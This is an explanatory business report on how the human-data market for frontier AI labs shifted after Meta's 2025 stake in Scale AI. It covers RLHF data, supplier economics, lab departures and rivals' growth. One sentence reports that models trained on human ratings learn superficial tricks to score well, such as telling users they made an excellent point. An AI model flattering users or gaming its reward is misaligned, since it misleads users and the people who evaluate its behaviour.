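# How the human-data market for frontier AI labs changed after Meta's 2025 stake in Scale AI

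## What human-data companies sell, and who led the market before June 2025

Human data is the AI industry's name for the examples, ratings, scoring criteria and tasks that people make to train or test AI models. The main buyers are frontier labs such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, which develop the most capable general models. The labs get much of this data from outside suppliers, who recruit the people, direct them and check their work. Nobody publishes good statistics on total spending. *Feeding the machine* (Josh Dzieza and Hayden Field, 2025) reports rough estimates from investors and industry insiders of more than $10 billion for 2025, the vast majority of it from about five buyers.

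Scale AI was the best-known supplier of human data. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and several of Scale's other large customers reportedly pulled back. How much the deal changed the market depends on what suppliers were already selling and which companies already led.

### What a lab buys

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. After this, it writes fluently but follows instructions badly. Most of the human data labs buy now goes into post-training, the further training that shapes how the model behaves. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the classic recipe, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

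Contractors first wrote example answers. They took a prompt, such as a request for a short story about a bear at the beach, and wrote the reply a good assistant would give. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate such replies to about 13,000 prompts.

Next came comparisons. For some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and OpenAI used the pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single number as its score. If *a* is the score of the answer that the contractor preferred and *b* the score of the other, training reduces the quantity

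loss = −log σ(*a* − *b*)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above its rival and large when the order is wrong, so the reward model gradually becomes a cheap stand-in for the contractors' judgement. InstructGPT then wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training pushed InstructGPT towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

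The results explain why labs were willing to pay. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Most of these labelers had also helped produce the model's training data, but Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers who had produced none preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

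InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and models trained on ratings learn superficial ways to score well, such as telling users that they have made an excellent point. Labs therefore also buy rubrics, which are written lists of weighted criteria that a person or another model uses to score an answer. Writing a good rubric for medical or legal questions requires a doctor or a lawyer.

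Labs also buy test tasks, which show what a model still gets wrong. OpenAI paid its InstructGPT contractors to score answers from 1 to 7 and flag faults such as invented facts, using prompts it had kept out of training. Scale launched its own testing product in April 2025. It had a commercial interest in testing because a lab that finds a weakness in its model may then buy data to fix it.

### One job, from instructions to delivery

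For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale and Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Candidates took a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they could spot harmful text. Those who did well went through onboarding and received detailed written instructions for each task, and OpenAI's researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI then used the contractors' answers and rankings in training.

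In that case the lab did much of the managing. In an earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI left more of it to the supplier. It gave Scale instructions and about 100 worked examples. OpenAI's software then sent Scale each prompt with four candidate texts, and Scale returned a number from 0 to 3 showing which one the contractor had chosen. The data was easy to order but hard to check, because OpenAI's own researchers agreed with one another on only about 60% of these choices. When a contractor disagreed with them, it could be a mistake or a difference of taste.

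Much of what a supplier sells is a way to manage this problem. *Scale AI*, a company profile by Sawhney, Maini and Burch for the research firm Contrary Research, describes the stages of a job on Scale's self-service product. The customer writes rules, with examples of good and bad work. Workers complete a small calibration batch and comment on the instructions. The customer audits their answers, rewrites any ambiguous instructions and turns some of the audited answers into test questions. The large production batch then begins, with training and periodic checks for the workers, and the finished tasks go back to the customer.

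For workers, the job by early 2025 looked like reasonably paid but irregular freelancing. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes several journalists who worked on Outlier, Scale's platform for language-model work. Carla McCanna, a recent journalism graduate, worked nearly full-time for about $35 an hour. Eliza Partika, a freelancer in California, mostly earned $17 to $20 an hour reviewing anonymised conversations from products such as Meta AI and ChatGPT. If a user had asked for a cover letter, she checked that it drew on the experience required in the job description, made grammatical sense and had the right tone. Cory Clark, a photojournalist in Philadelphia, ran short of projects in the summer of 2024 and had to find a second part-time job.

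Jobs take longer when workers must write criteria as well as give ratings. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026) describes a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who was screened by an AI interviewer for Mercor, one of Scale's newer rivals. Katya signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software, then joined hundreds of people writing prompts, ideal answers and checklists of what made those answers ideal. Each task took several hours and then went to other workers for review. Two days later, Mercor paused the project, and it cancelled the project soon afterwards.

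Managers on that project called the lab only "the client", which is standard practice. But the supplier knows who the client is, and can tell roughly from the instructions what the lab is trying to improve in its next model. Labs therefore care about a supplier's neutrality, meaning its independence from their rivals.

### How suppliers make money

The lab pays the supplier, which pays contractors to do the work and keeps the difference. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, lists Scale's pay-as-you-go prices for image work as 2 cents per image and 6 cents per annotation, with discounts for larger customers who commit to a yearly volume. Scale has to pay people for every new batch, whereas a software company can write a program once and sell it many times. Sawhney and colleagues therefore put Scale's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors'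 pay, at perhaps 50 to 60%, compared with an average of 75% for software companies.

Private companies choose which figures to release, and the figures are easy to confuse. For example, a hypothetical supplier opens in October and signs a $20 million contract. It does $0.5 million of work in October, $1 million in November and $1.5 million in December, and pays its contractors a total of $1.8 million for the three months.

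- Its bookings, the value of the contracts it signed, are $20 million.
- Its run rate, December's revenue multiplied by twelve, is $18 million.
- Its revenue for the year is $3 million.
- Its gross margin is 40%, because $1.2 million of the $3 million remains.

Scale's own 2024 figures need the same care, because only one of them measures money earned over the year. Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Expects to More Than Double Sales to $2 Billion* (2025) cites an unnamed person for revenue of about $870 million for the year and a year-end run rate of $1.5 billion. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by an investment firm, quotes a Scale spokesman on "more than $1.5 billion in new business", which refers to bookings.

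The $1.5 billion run rate is a little hard to reconcile with Scale's sales. *Scale AI's Sales Nearly Quadrupled in First Half* (Weinberg, 2024) reported almost $400 million for the first six months of 2024. That leaves an average of roughly $80 million a month for the rest of the year, but the run rate implies $125 million a month. Either sales jumped at the very end of 2024 or the run rate measured something other than a typical month.

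Suppliers also depend on very few customers. Appen, an Australian company and earlier leader in data labelling, drew 80% of its revenue from Microsoft, Apple, Meta, Google and Amazon. Its market value was above $4.3 billion in August 2020 but had fallen by 97% by late 2025.

### Scale and Surge on the eve of the deal

Wang and Lucy Guo, who had met while working at Quora, founded Scale in 2016 and soon focused on labelling images for self-driving cars. A car's vision system learns from pictures in which people have marked objects such as stop signs and traffic cones. Scale organised that work through a platform called Remotasks, whose workforce Sawhney and colleagues put at 240,000 people in Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela. Scale later expanded into work on satellite images, online shopping and US government contracts. Guo left in 2018.

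Scale was working on language models in 2019, well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made chatbot training a large business. It launched Outlier in 2023, and its customers included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Revenue rose from $335 million in 2023 to about $870 million in 2024, which fits the 160% growth that Scale's spokesman publicly claimed.

In May 2024, Scale raised $1 billion, and Wang predicted that it would be profitable by the end of the year (Goldman, 2024, *Scale AI secures $1B funding at $14B valuation*). The new investors included Meta, Amazon and the chipmaker AMD. Meta had therefore already invested in Scale before June 2025, but in 2024 it was one of about twenty backers.

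Scale had told prospective investors to expect more than $1 billion in revenue for 2024. It fell about 15% short and also missed its profit target, according to investor documents reported in *Scale AI Missed Revenue and Profit Targets Ahead of Share Sale* (Weinberg and Huang, 2025). Investors seemed untroubled, as by April 2025 Scale was arranging a share sale that valued it at around $25 billion. It expected $2 billion in revenue for 2025.

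Surge AI took almost the opposite course. Edwin Chen started it in 2020 after working at Google, Facebook and Twitter, where he was dismayed by the mislabelled data that vendors supplied. He used a couple of million dollars of savings, according to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, and took no outside investment. OpenAI became a customer in 2021 and Anthropic in 2022. Surge recruits through a subsidiary, Data Annotation. Applicants take tests that mimic the work, and those who are hired are still checked through hidden quizzes and manual reviews. Surge charges 1.5 to 10 times as much as its competitors. Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024, the year it also invested in Scale, so the large labs were already dividing their orders among vendors.

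Scale was the best-known data-labelling firm, but Surge was the largest (Palazzolo and Weinberg, 2025, *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI*). Contrary Research puts Surge's 2024 revenue at $1.2 billion. Vinn and Hu (2025), in *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion*, report only that it exceeded $1 billion, as does Chen's speaker biography for RAISE Summit, a technology conference. Surge publishes no accounts, so the exact figure is uncertain, but even $1 billion is more than Scale's $870 million. The gap in sales to AI labs was probably wider still, because Scale's revenue also included work for governments and other companies.

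The usual explanation is that Surge sold expertise and Scale sold cheap labour, a contrast drawn in SiliconANGLE's *Data labeling startup Surge AI reportedly seeking $1B in first capital raise* (2025). It fits Scale's Remotasks platform much better than its Outlier platform, which by 2025 was paying an American with a master's degree $35 an hour, somewhat more than the roughly $30 that Dzieza and Field give for Surge. The heads of Surge, Mercor and Handshake have all said that Scale had quality problems before Meta invested, but they are competitors, so their claims should be given less weight. Workers' complaints about pay are harder to dismiss as rivalry. By early 2025 Scale faced lawsuits in California over wages, and in May Surge faced a similar suit.

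### The recruiters

Four smaller rivals came to the business from recruitment, and each had entered it, or was entering it, before Meta's deal.

Turing, founded in 2018, matched companies with software engineers. OpenAI approached it in 2022 for help training models to write code, and Turing made training data its main business. In March 2025 investors valued it at $2.2 billion.

Micro1 began in 2022 as a staffing agency that used AI to vet engineers. It too had moved into data work, but it was much smaller than the others, with a run rate of about $10 million at the start of 2025.

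Mercor's three founders, all 19 at the time, started the company in 2023 to place overseas engineers with technology companies using AI interviews. Early in 2024, Scale asked it for 1,200 software engineers. When the engineers complained about missed pay, Brendan Foody, the chief executive, decided to sell to the labs directly. Contrary Research dates Mercor's move into AI training to after the Meta deal. That date is hard to reconcile with this account and with Contrary Research's own profile of Mercor, which gives $75 million in annual recurring revenue (a measure close to run rate) for February 2025.

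Handshake had run a job site for students and recent graduates since 2014, and more than a thousand college career centres paid for access. Outlier's recruiter found McCanna through Handshake. During 2024 the established data companies asked Handshake for experts, and early in 2025 its chief executive, Garrett Lord, started a data business so that Handshake could supply the labs directly.

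## Meta's stake in Scale AI and the customers who pulled back, June 2025 to December 2026

Meta completed its investment in Scale on 12 June 2025, paying $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake. Alexandr Wang left to run Meta's new "superintelligence" group but kept a seat on Scale's board. Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer and a former Uber executive, took over as interim chief executive. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reports that Scale had roughly 1,500 employees at the time. Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) puts the number who followed Wang at about ten.

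### What Meta's money bought

The widely quoted $29 billion valuation of Scale comes from dividing the $14.3 billion Meta paid by its 49% stake, which gives about $29.2 billion. That was double the valuation at which investors had bought shares in May 2024, but only about a sixth more than the $25 billion at which Scale had been arranging a share sale in April 2025. It is a poor guide to what an ordinary investor would have paid, because Meta was also getting Wang and a larger supply of data.

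Most of the cash went to Scale's existing shareholders as a dividend, so they were paid and still kept a stake in the company, according to Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal*. Newcomer expected Scale to lose business from Google and OpenAI. Meta responded that its own sales team could more than make up for the loss.

In its accounts for the second quarter of 2025, Meta described its stake in Scale as a non-voting minority interest and said it had no significant influence over Scale's operations. However, Newcomer cited a person familiar with the terms who said that Meta would transfer its voting rights to Wang, who had not previously had voting control. CNBC's *Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky* reports a Scale spokesperson's confirmation that Meta has no voting power, but this does not settle whether Wang received those rights. If Newcomer's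 source was right, a Meta executive gained control of a company that Meta says it does not significantly influence.

The deal also committed Scale to future work for Meta. In *Meta's $15 billion investment in Scale AI comes with a hidden perk*, Albergotti (2025) cited two people who said that a large part of the money came with this condition, and described the investment as partly an advance payment for data. This is a little hard to reconcile with Meta's accounts, which record $13.79 billion as an equity investment and leave only about $0.5 billion of the reported $14.3 billion for anything else. Either the prepayment was a small part of the deal, or the price of the shares included the promise of work. Both companies confirmed that they would do more business together, but neither gave a yearly figure when announcing the deal.

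### The customers

Google was Scale's largest customer, and its departure is the one the deal most plausibly caused. Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), which carries a Reuters story, cites five unnamed sources. Google had spent some $150 million with Scale in 2024, about 17% of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. The week news of the deal broke, Google talked to several of Scale's rivals about taking over the work, and it wanted to move all its key contracts. Three of the sources said Google had been trying to spread its orders among more suppliers for over a year, so some of the $200 million might have gone elsewhere without the deal.

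A Google spokesperson declined to comment on the split to TIME but pointed the magazine to a published report that Google was winding down its work with Scale (Perrigo, 2025, *How Meta's $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry*).

After a week of conflicting accounts, OpenAI confirmed that it was leaving Scale. Forbes reported that OpenAI had been winding down its work with Scale for months, but Scale denied any change in OpenAI's spending (Ticong, *$14B Meta Investment in Scale AI Boosts Plans for Superintelligence Lab*). Then OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a conference in Paris that OpenAI bought from many vendors and did not want to "ice the ecosystem" whenever one company bought into another. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*, took this to mean that OpenAI would keep working with Scale.

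*OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson had confirmed the phase-out three days after Nolan's article, contradicting Friar's remark. The spokesperson said that Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data and that the phase-out had begun before Meta's investment. Over the previous six to twelve months, OpenAI had concluded that it needed more specialised expertise than Scale could provide. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid looking as if it was reacting to Meta, but the sources in the Reuters story also dated the decision to several months earlier. Friar's remark may have been true of the remaining contracts, but it left out that OpenAI was phasing them out.

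The evidence on xAI and Microsoft is thinner. One of Reuters' sources said that xAI, Elon Musk's lab, was looking to leave, and xAI did not respond to a request for comment. The same story described Microsoft as backing away, and Microsoft declined to comment. In November 2025, CNBC cited multiple media reports that Google and xAI had paused their work, but it did not name Microsoft as having left. Scale AI's review of 2025 (Scale AI, 2026) still listed Microsoft as a partner on a Pentagon planning project and on government work in the Gulf, so the two companies kept doing other business even if Microsoft stopped buying data.

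So the only lab to confirm that it was leaving Scale had started to do so before Meta's investment.

### What a rival could learn through Scale

A supplier that fills a lab's orders for human data for a year can piece together a fair part of the lab's plans. Suppose a lab orders 5,000 tasks in which accountants correct tax returns drafted by its next model. The instructions show what the lab counts as a good return. The prompts show where the current model fails, since a lab has little reason to pay for practice at what its model already does well. The drafts show how capable the unreleased model has become. The size of the order shows how much the lab cares about tax work, and the deadline hints at when training will start.

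Customers often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products, and according to Reuters' sources, they worried that Meta would learn their research priorities and road maps. Perrigo, citing industry insiders, adds that the labs all tend to arrive at the same methods eventually. A lab is therefore protecting a temporary lead, which a rival might shorten without seeing the data if it had a good description of what the data was for.

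Any outside supplier holds its customers' secrets, whoever owns it. As a non-voting shareholder, Meta would ordinarily see Scale's accounts, which might show how much the largest customers spend. It would not ordinarily see customers' instructions, prompts or model outputs, and it cannot vote to appoint managers who would hand them over.

Wang is a likelier route. Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) describes him as both Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer, and directors normally discuss plans and results in some detail. He and the employees who went with him to Meta also remember what they knew in June 2025. Meta also has some leverage as a customer, because Scale would find it harder to refuse a company that supplied a large share of its revenue.

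Scale answered most of these points within a week. In *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, Lennon and Levinson (2025) promised that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or customers' confidential information, and that Scale would keep each customer's data separate. They also said Wang would have no part in daily operations, would owe a legal duty to Scale as a director, and would be subject to rules that included stepping aside from matters where he had a conflict of interest. In Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025), Droege said Meta had been a customer since 2019 and had no "preferential access."

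These promises address concerns about Meta as a shareholder fairly well. They address concerns about Wang as a director only if he keeps to them, which customers cannot easily check. The security certificates that Scale listed do not help with this, because they cover its systems rather than a director's discretion. No rule can remove what Wang already knew, although that knowledge loses value as the labs move on to new models. A lab that left for this reason in June 2025 would have had a weaker case for staying away by the end of 2026.

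In November 2025, Scale's chief financial officer, Dennis Cinelli, told CNBC that Scale was "not captive to Meta" and was still in business with all its customers. The second claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement five months earlier, unless OpenAI had kept some small piece of work going. CNBC also noted that Scale's website listed Meta as a customer but not OpenAI, Google or xAI. These omissions are weak evidence by themselves, because labs often prefer to keep their suppliers secret.

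The most vocal advocates of neutrality were executives whose companies stood to gain business from it. Jonathan Siddharth, Turing's chief executive, told Reuters that neutrality was "no longer optional" for the leading labs, and told TIME that Turing had added $50 million in potential contracts in two weeks. Garrett Lord of Handshake compared the labs to carmakers who would not want competitors walking through their factories, and said that demand had tripled overnight. Ryan Kolln, who runs Appen, likened the deal to an explosion in an oil pipeline between Russia and Europe. Manu Sharma of Labelbox, another competitor, predicted hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue from customers leaving Scale. Brendan Foody said that many labs now wanted to employ data workers directly, which would require the recruitment technology that his company, Mercor, sells.

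A Scale spokesperson told TIME, which disclosed a technology partnership with Scale, that smaller competitors were spreading false claims for their own gain. Those competitors did stand to gain, but Google opened talks with Scale's rivals within days, and a company does not usually move $200 million of work because of a competitor's sales pitch.

The labs' objection was also narrow. They accepted suppliers that worked for their rivals, but some would not accept one that a rival half owned and whose founder that rival employed. They had shared suppliers for years, and they stayed with Scale in 2024, when Meta was already a customer and a small shareholder. Meta itself trusts outside suppliers with its plans. It was a large customer of Surge in 2024, and it used Mercor until it suspended that work over a data breach, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training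 secrets at risk* (2026).

### Layoffs and a turn to applications

In July 2025 Scale laid off 200 full-time employees, roughly 14% of its workforce. In his memo, as quoted by CNBC, Droege wrote of becoming more nimble and reacting faster to market shifts, though the timing suggests that losing work from AI labs may have contributed.

Scale's new strategy was to sell more finished software. Its applications business builds AI tools for individual companies and government bodies, such as a system that aims to get expert advice to doctors treating rare conditions. In his first letter as interim chief executive, Droege wrote that Scale had been building this business for several years and would "double down" on it. According to Forbes, his first order of business was to shift investment away from data labelling, and the customers include Ernst & Young, Paramount and Cisco. These companies do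 not compete with Meta to build frontier models, so they have less reason to worry about who owns Scale.

The Pentagon did not pull back from Scale after Meta took its stake. It signed a $99 million contract with the company in August 2025 and another, worth up to $100 million, in September. The head of Scale's public-sector business said the Pentagon was soon "pushing the limits" of the September contract, and in May 2026 the Pentagon awarded Scale one worth up to $500 million, according to Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). The size of such a contract is a poor guide to any one year's revenue, since the government may spend the money over several years and does not always have to spend up to the limit.

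Data remained a larger business for Scale than applications. In a September 2025 conference interview, reported in Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege*, Droege put applications at $200 million to $300 million and called the data business "very, very large". Scale also found data customers outside the frontier labs. During 2025 it added ten robotics companies as customers and delivered more than 150,000 hours of data for robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

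### What Scale earned in 2025

Scale called 2025 its highest-revenue year ever. *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal* (Heath, 2026) also described it as the company's best year, and added that Scale had signed more than half of the year's contracts in a single quarter. These descriptions are based on figures that measure different things.

| Figure for 2025 | Source | What it measures |
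|---|---|---|
| "Just shy of" $1 billion | Forbes, from Scale | Revenue earned by the whole company during the year |
| Over $1 billion in "new business" | Scale AI | Most likely bookings, some of which Scale will earn later |
| $1 billion a year | Heath | Run rate |
| "More than doubling" | Scale AI | Revenue of the applications business alone, in the second half of the year |

Only the Forbes figure gives Scale's revenue for all of 2025. Revenue in 2024 was $870 million, so Scale grew by at most 15% in 2025, after growing by 160% in 2024. The 15% is a little uncertain, because a Scale spokesperson told CNBC in August 2025 that revenue for 2024 had been "close to $1 billion", which is almost exactly how Scale later described 2025. Scale had expected $2 billion in 2025 and earned about half of that. The Meta deal cannot explain the whole shortfall, because OpenAI was already leaving and Scale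 had also missed its 2024 forecast.

Droege said in September that Scale had grown every month since the Meta deal, and Cinelli said the same of the data business in November. This could be true even if Google had left, provided most of the loss came in June and later growth was measured from that lower level. But Scale also reported that the data business had its best results in the second half of the year and had become profitable. The layoffs may account for some of the profit. If the best results include sales, other customers must have made up for what Google stopped buying. Meta is the obvious candidate because it promised to deepen the two companies' work on data, but neither company has published Meta's share of Scale's revenue.

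Data and applications together added at most about $130 million over the year, a modest sum that includes both the "strong" growth Scale reported in data and the rapid growth in applications.

### New managers and the missing labs

Droege remained interim chief executive for more than a year. On 30 July 2026 Scale named Francis deSouza as his replacement, starting on 10 August. DeSouza had been chief operating officer of Google Cloud and had earlier run the genomics company Illumina. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, read the choice of an enterprise-sales veteran as a sign of where Scale was heading. Scale expected applications to overtake data within 18 months, by early 2028, but deSouza said in Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* that the need for data labelling would keep growing too.

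On 1 December 2026, Scale announced that Paul Vogel, a former chief financial officer of Spotify, would succeed Cinelli on 11 January 2027. In Scale AI's *Scale Appoints Paul Vogel as Chief Financial Officer* (2026), deSouza spoke of expanding the applications business and deepening work with the world's leading AI labs.

Two days later, news broke that Scale was cutting jobs in the team that does that lab work. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) put the number at dozens, citing a person familiar with the matter. A Scale spokesperson confirmed that the company had eliminated some roles but gave no number, and said it was still investing in its frontier data business.

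There is no public confirmation that OpenAI, Google or xAI has resumed buying data from Scale. Faisal names OpenAI and Google among the labs the reduced team serves but gives no source, and Scale's executives speak of "leading labs" without naming any. Sina Finance's list of Scale's customers in December 2026 consists of Ernst & Young, the Mayo Clinic, the US Department of Defense and Meta.

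## How Surge, Mercor, Turing, Handshake and Micro1 grew, July 2025 to December 2026

In June 2025 the chief executives of several Scale rivals said labs were rushing to their companies. Mercor, Micro1 and Surge did grow over the following months, Mercor by far the most. There is little public evidence of what Turing and Handshake gained.

| Company | Funding, before or after the June 2025 deal | Latest revenue figure | Named customers |
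|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | After, only discussed: up to $1 billion at more than $15 billion (July 2025) | About $1.4 billion for 2025 | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic |
| Turing | Before, closed: a round at $2.2 billion (March 2025) | – | OpenAI |
| Handshake | No confirmed round since the deal | – | – |
| Micro1 | After, closed: $35 million at $500 million (September 2025) | Run rate above $100 million (late 2025) | Microsoft |
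| Mercor | Before, closed: $100 million at $2 billion (February 2025). After, closed: $350 million at $10 billion (October 2025) and $750 million at $20 billion (November 2026) | $614 million for the first half of 2026; run rate of about $3 billion (October 2026) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab |

### Surge, Turing, Handshake and Micro1

Surge looked best placed to gain, since it was already larger than Scale and, according to a wiki page about the company, sold to most of the same labs. Less than three weeks after Meta's deal, Reuters (2025) reported that Surge was in early talks to raise up to $1 billion. Surge was already profitable, and part of the money would have gone to employees who wanted to sell shares. The talks do not seem to have produced an investment, since Contrary Research still described Surge as having no outside capital in September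 2026.

*Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) puts Surge's valuation at $30 billion and its 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion. The valuation also comes from talks in 2025, and no investor is known to have invested at that valuation. If Surge's revenue was $1.2 billion in 2024, it grew by about 17%, hardly faster than Scale's. The $200 million increase would be at least as much as Google had planned to spend with Scale in 2025, but there is no evidence of where Google's money went.

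Turing and Handshake made some of the boldest claims about demand. Turing's Jonathan Siddharth cited $50 million in potential contracts, which the company may or may not have signed. Handshake's Garrett Lord said demand tripled "overnight", but the company had started its data business only months earlier, so the increase could have been small in dollars. Investors agreed to Turing's $2.2 billion valuation three months before Meta's deal with Scale, so it doesn't reflect the deal's effects.

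Micro1's revenue run rate rose from roughly $7 million at the start of 2025 to above $100 million by the end of the year, according to TechCrunch's *Micro1, a Scale AI competitor, touts crossing $100M ARR*. The year-end figure was more than double the one Micro1 reported in September, when it announced its $35 million funding round. TechCrunch says Micro1, Mercor and Surge began growing faster after OpenAI and Google reportedly cut ties with Scale. The timing is consistent with work moving from Scale to these companies, but it does not show how much of their new work had previously gone to Scale.

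Micro1's chief executive, Ali Ansari, expected the whole market to grow roughly seven- to tenfold within two years, from $10–15 billion a year to nearly $100 billion. His company raises money on such expectations. In 2025, Surge grew far more slowly than that, while Mercor grew much faster.

### Mercor's growth

Mercor was growing quickly before Meta's deal. Sacra puts its run rate at about $35 million at the end of 2024. By March 2025 it was $100 million, according to AllMind, a site that summarises business news, and it was approaching $450 million when Mercor began to discuss its October 2025 funding round. Sacra estimates it rose to $760 million at the end of 2025, $2 billion in June 2026 and $3 billion at the end of October.

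Work that left Scale can explain only a small part of this growth. If Mercor had won all of the $200 million that Google planned to spend with Scale in 2025, that would equal about 7% of its October 2026 run rate. Meta's deal may have mattered more in the summer of 2025, when Mercor was much smaller and a single large contract could have doubled its sales.

Brendan Foody says the demand exists because banks, law firms and other companies do not want to give AI labs the data needed to automate their work, a reason that has little to do with Scale. The labs instead pay former employees of such companies who know how the work is done. In late 2025 Mercor paid some of these experts up to $200 an hour to fill out forms and write reports, according to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*.

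Investors raised their valuation of Mercor tenfold in 21 months. Felicis, a venture capital firm, led the October 2025 round, which valued the company at $10 billion. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that by July 2026 Mercor was telling investors it had at least one offer at a $20 billion valuation. Foody (2026) announced a $750 million round at that valuation on 10 November in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, with investors including Nvidia and Salesforce.

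Mercor's $750 million raise includes a tender, in which employees sell existing shares and keep the proceeds. Riley (2026) points out in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that Mercor has not disclosed how much went to employees. The company may therefore have received much less than $750 million.

### What Mercor keeps

Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents seen by The Information. This implies gross revenue of about $361 million for 2025.

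Some later reports described the 70% as growth over the same six months a year earlier, including 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of the article. That cannot be right, because Mercor would have had to earn $361 million in the first half of 2025, when its run rate in March was only $100 million.

Gross revenue is everything customers pay, before Mercor pays its contractors. Suppose a lab pays $150 for an hour of a lawyer's time and the lawyer receives $100. Mercor counts $150 as revenue. A recruitment agency that introduced the same lawyer for a $50 fee would count only $50, although both companies would have $50 left for staff and profit. Accounting rules generally allow the larger figure when a company is responsible for the work itself rather than just the introduction. Foody has said openly that Mercor's figures are gross, but headlines comparing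 them with a software company's revenue usually omit this.

Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. 茄子 gives its gross margin as 27% for 2025 and 33% for the second quarter of 2026, and 周 (2026) reports the same second-quarter margin in *揭秘Mercor*. Mercor therefore kept about $97 million of its 2025 revenue, and roughly $200 million of its first-half 2026 revenue if the second-quarter margin held throughout.

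At a $20 billion valuation, Mercor is worth ten times its June revenue run rate but about thirty times its gross profit at that rate. Scale, with an estimated gross margin of 50 to 60%, may have made $500 million or more in gross profit on roughly $1 billion of revenue in 2025. Mercor needed a run rate of $2 billion to make a similar gross profit.

Mercor also has to cover its other costs from the third of revenue it keeps. Foody writes that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries. Both expenses seem to come out of that third, because contractors' pay already accounts for nearly all of the direct costs. Mercor made a profit of only $6 million in the first half of 2025.

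Foody also writes that more than five million experts in Mercor's network are "getting paid" to train models. Two-thirds of $614 million is about $410 million, or $82 per expert over six months. Most of the five million have probably signed up but done little or no paid work, which would fit the tens of thousands of contractors Mercor had in late 2025.

Mercor told investors that its gross margin would reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. It could raise its margin by charging labs more, using software for some of the contractors' work, or paying contractors less. In November 2025 it ended a project called Musen, which paid thousands of people $21 an hour, and offered them work on a new project at $16. VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* quotes Mercor as saying the new project would give workers "greater earning stability". The price the lab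 paid Mercor is not public and may also have fallen. If it had been $30 an hour for both projects, Mercor's margin would have risen from 30% to 47%.

### Dependence on a few labs

In the first half of 2026, Mercor earned about $559 million, roughly 91% of its revenue, from companies that develop AI models. The Information names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers, along with two newer labs, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, but does not give each customer's share. If one lab accounted for 30% of sales, losing it would reduce Mercor's half-year revenue by more than $180 million.

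In a separate column, The Information's Julia Hornstein notes the danger to Mercor if one of these labs switched to a rival. Switching is fairly easy, because contractors are freelancers who can sign up with several suppliers, and the large labs already divide their orders among suppliers. A lab can also threaten to leave in order to push down prices. Before Meta's deal, Palazzolo observed that labs had cut back on data from time to time, and that suppliers were looking for other customers as a result.

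When a lab stops ordering, Mercor stops paying the contractors who did that lab's work, so its costs fall by about two-thirds of the lost revenue. A software company that loses a large customer usually has to keep paying its engineers. At Mercor, contractors bear much of the risk of losing a customer, as the workers on Musen found.

Mercor plans to depend less on the labs by testing and training AI systems for ordinary companies, and its fundraising material lists the bank Citi and the payments company Ramp as customers. It forecasts that AI start-ups and large companies outside the AI industry will together bring in more revenue than the labs by 2028, and that the labs will account for less than a third of its revenue by 2030. These other customers brought in about $55 million in the first half of 2026. Sales to them would have to grow tenfold to overtake sales to the labs, even if sales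 to the labs stopped growing.

Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures, which invested in the November round, expects the change to come as freely available models become good enough for companies to build on. That is plausible, but Mercor has yet to show such a change in its revenue.

### The breach of March 2026

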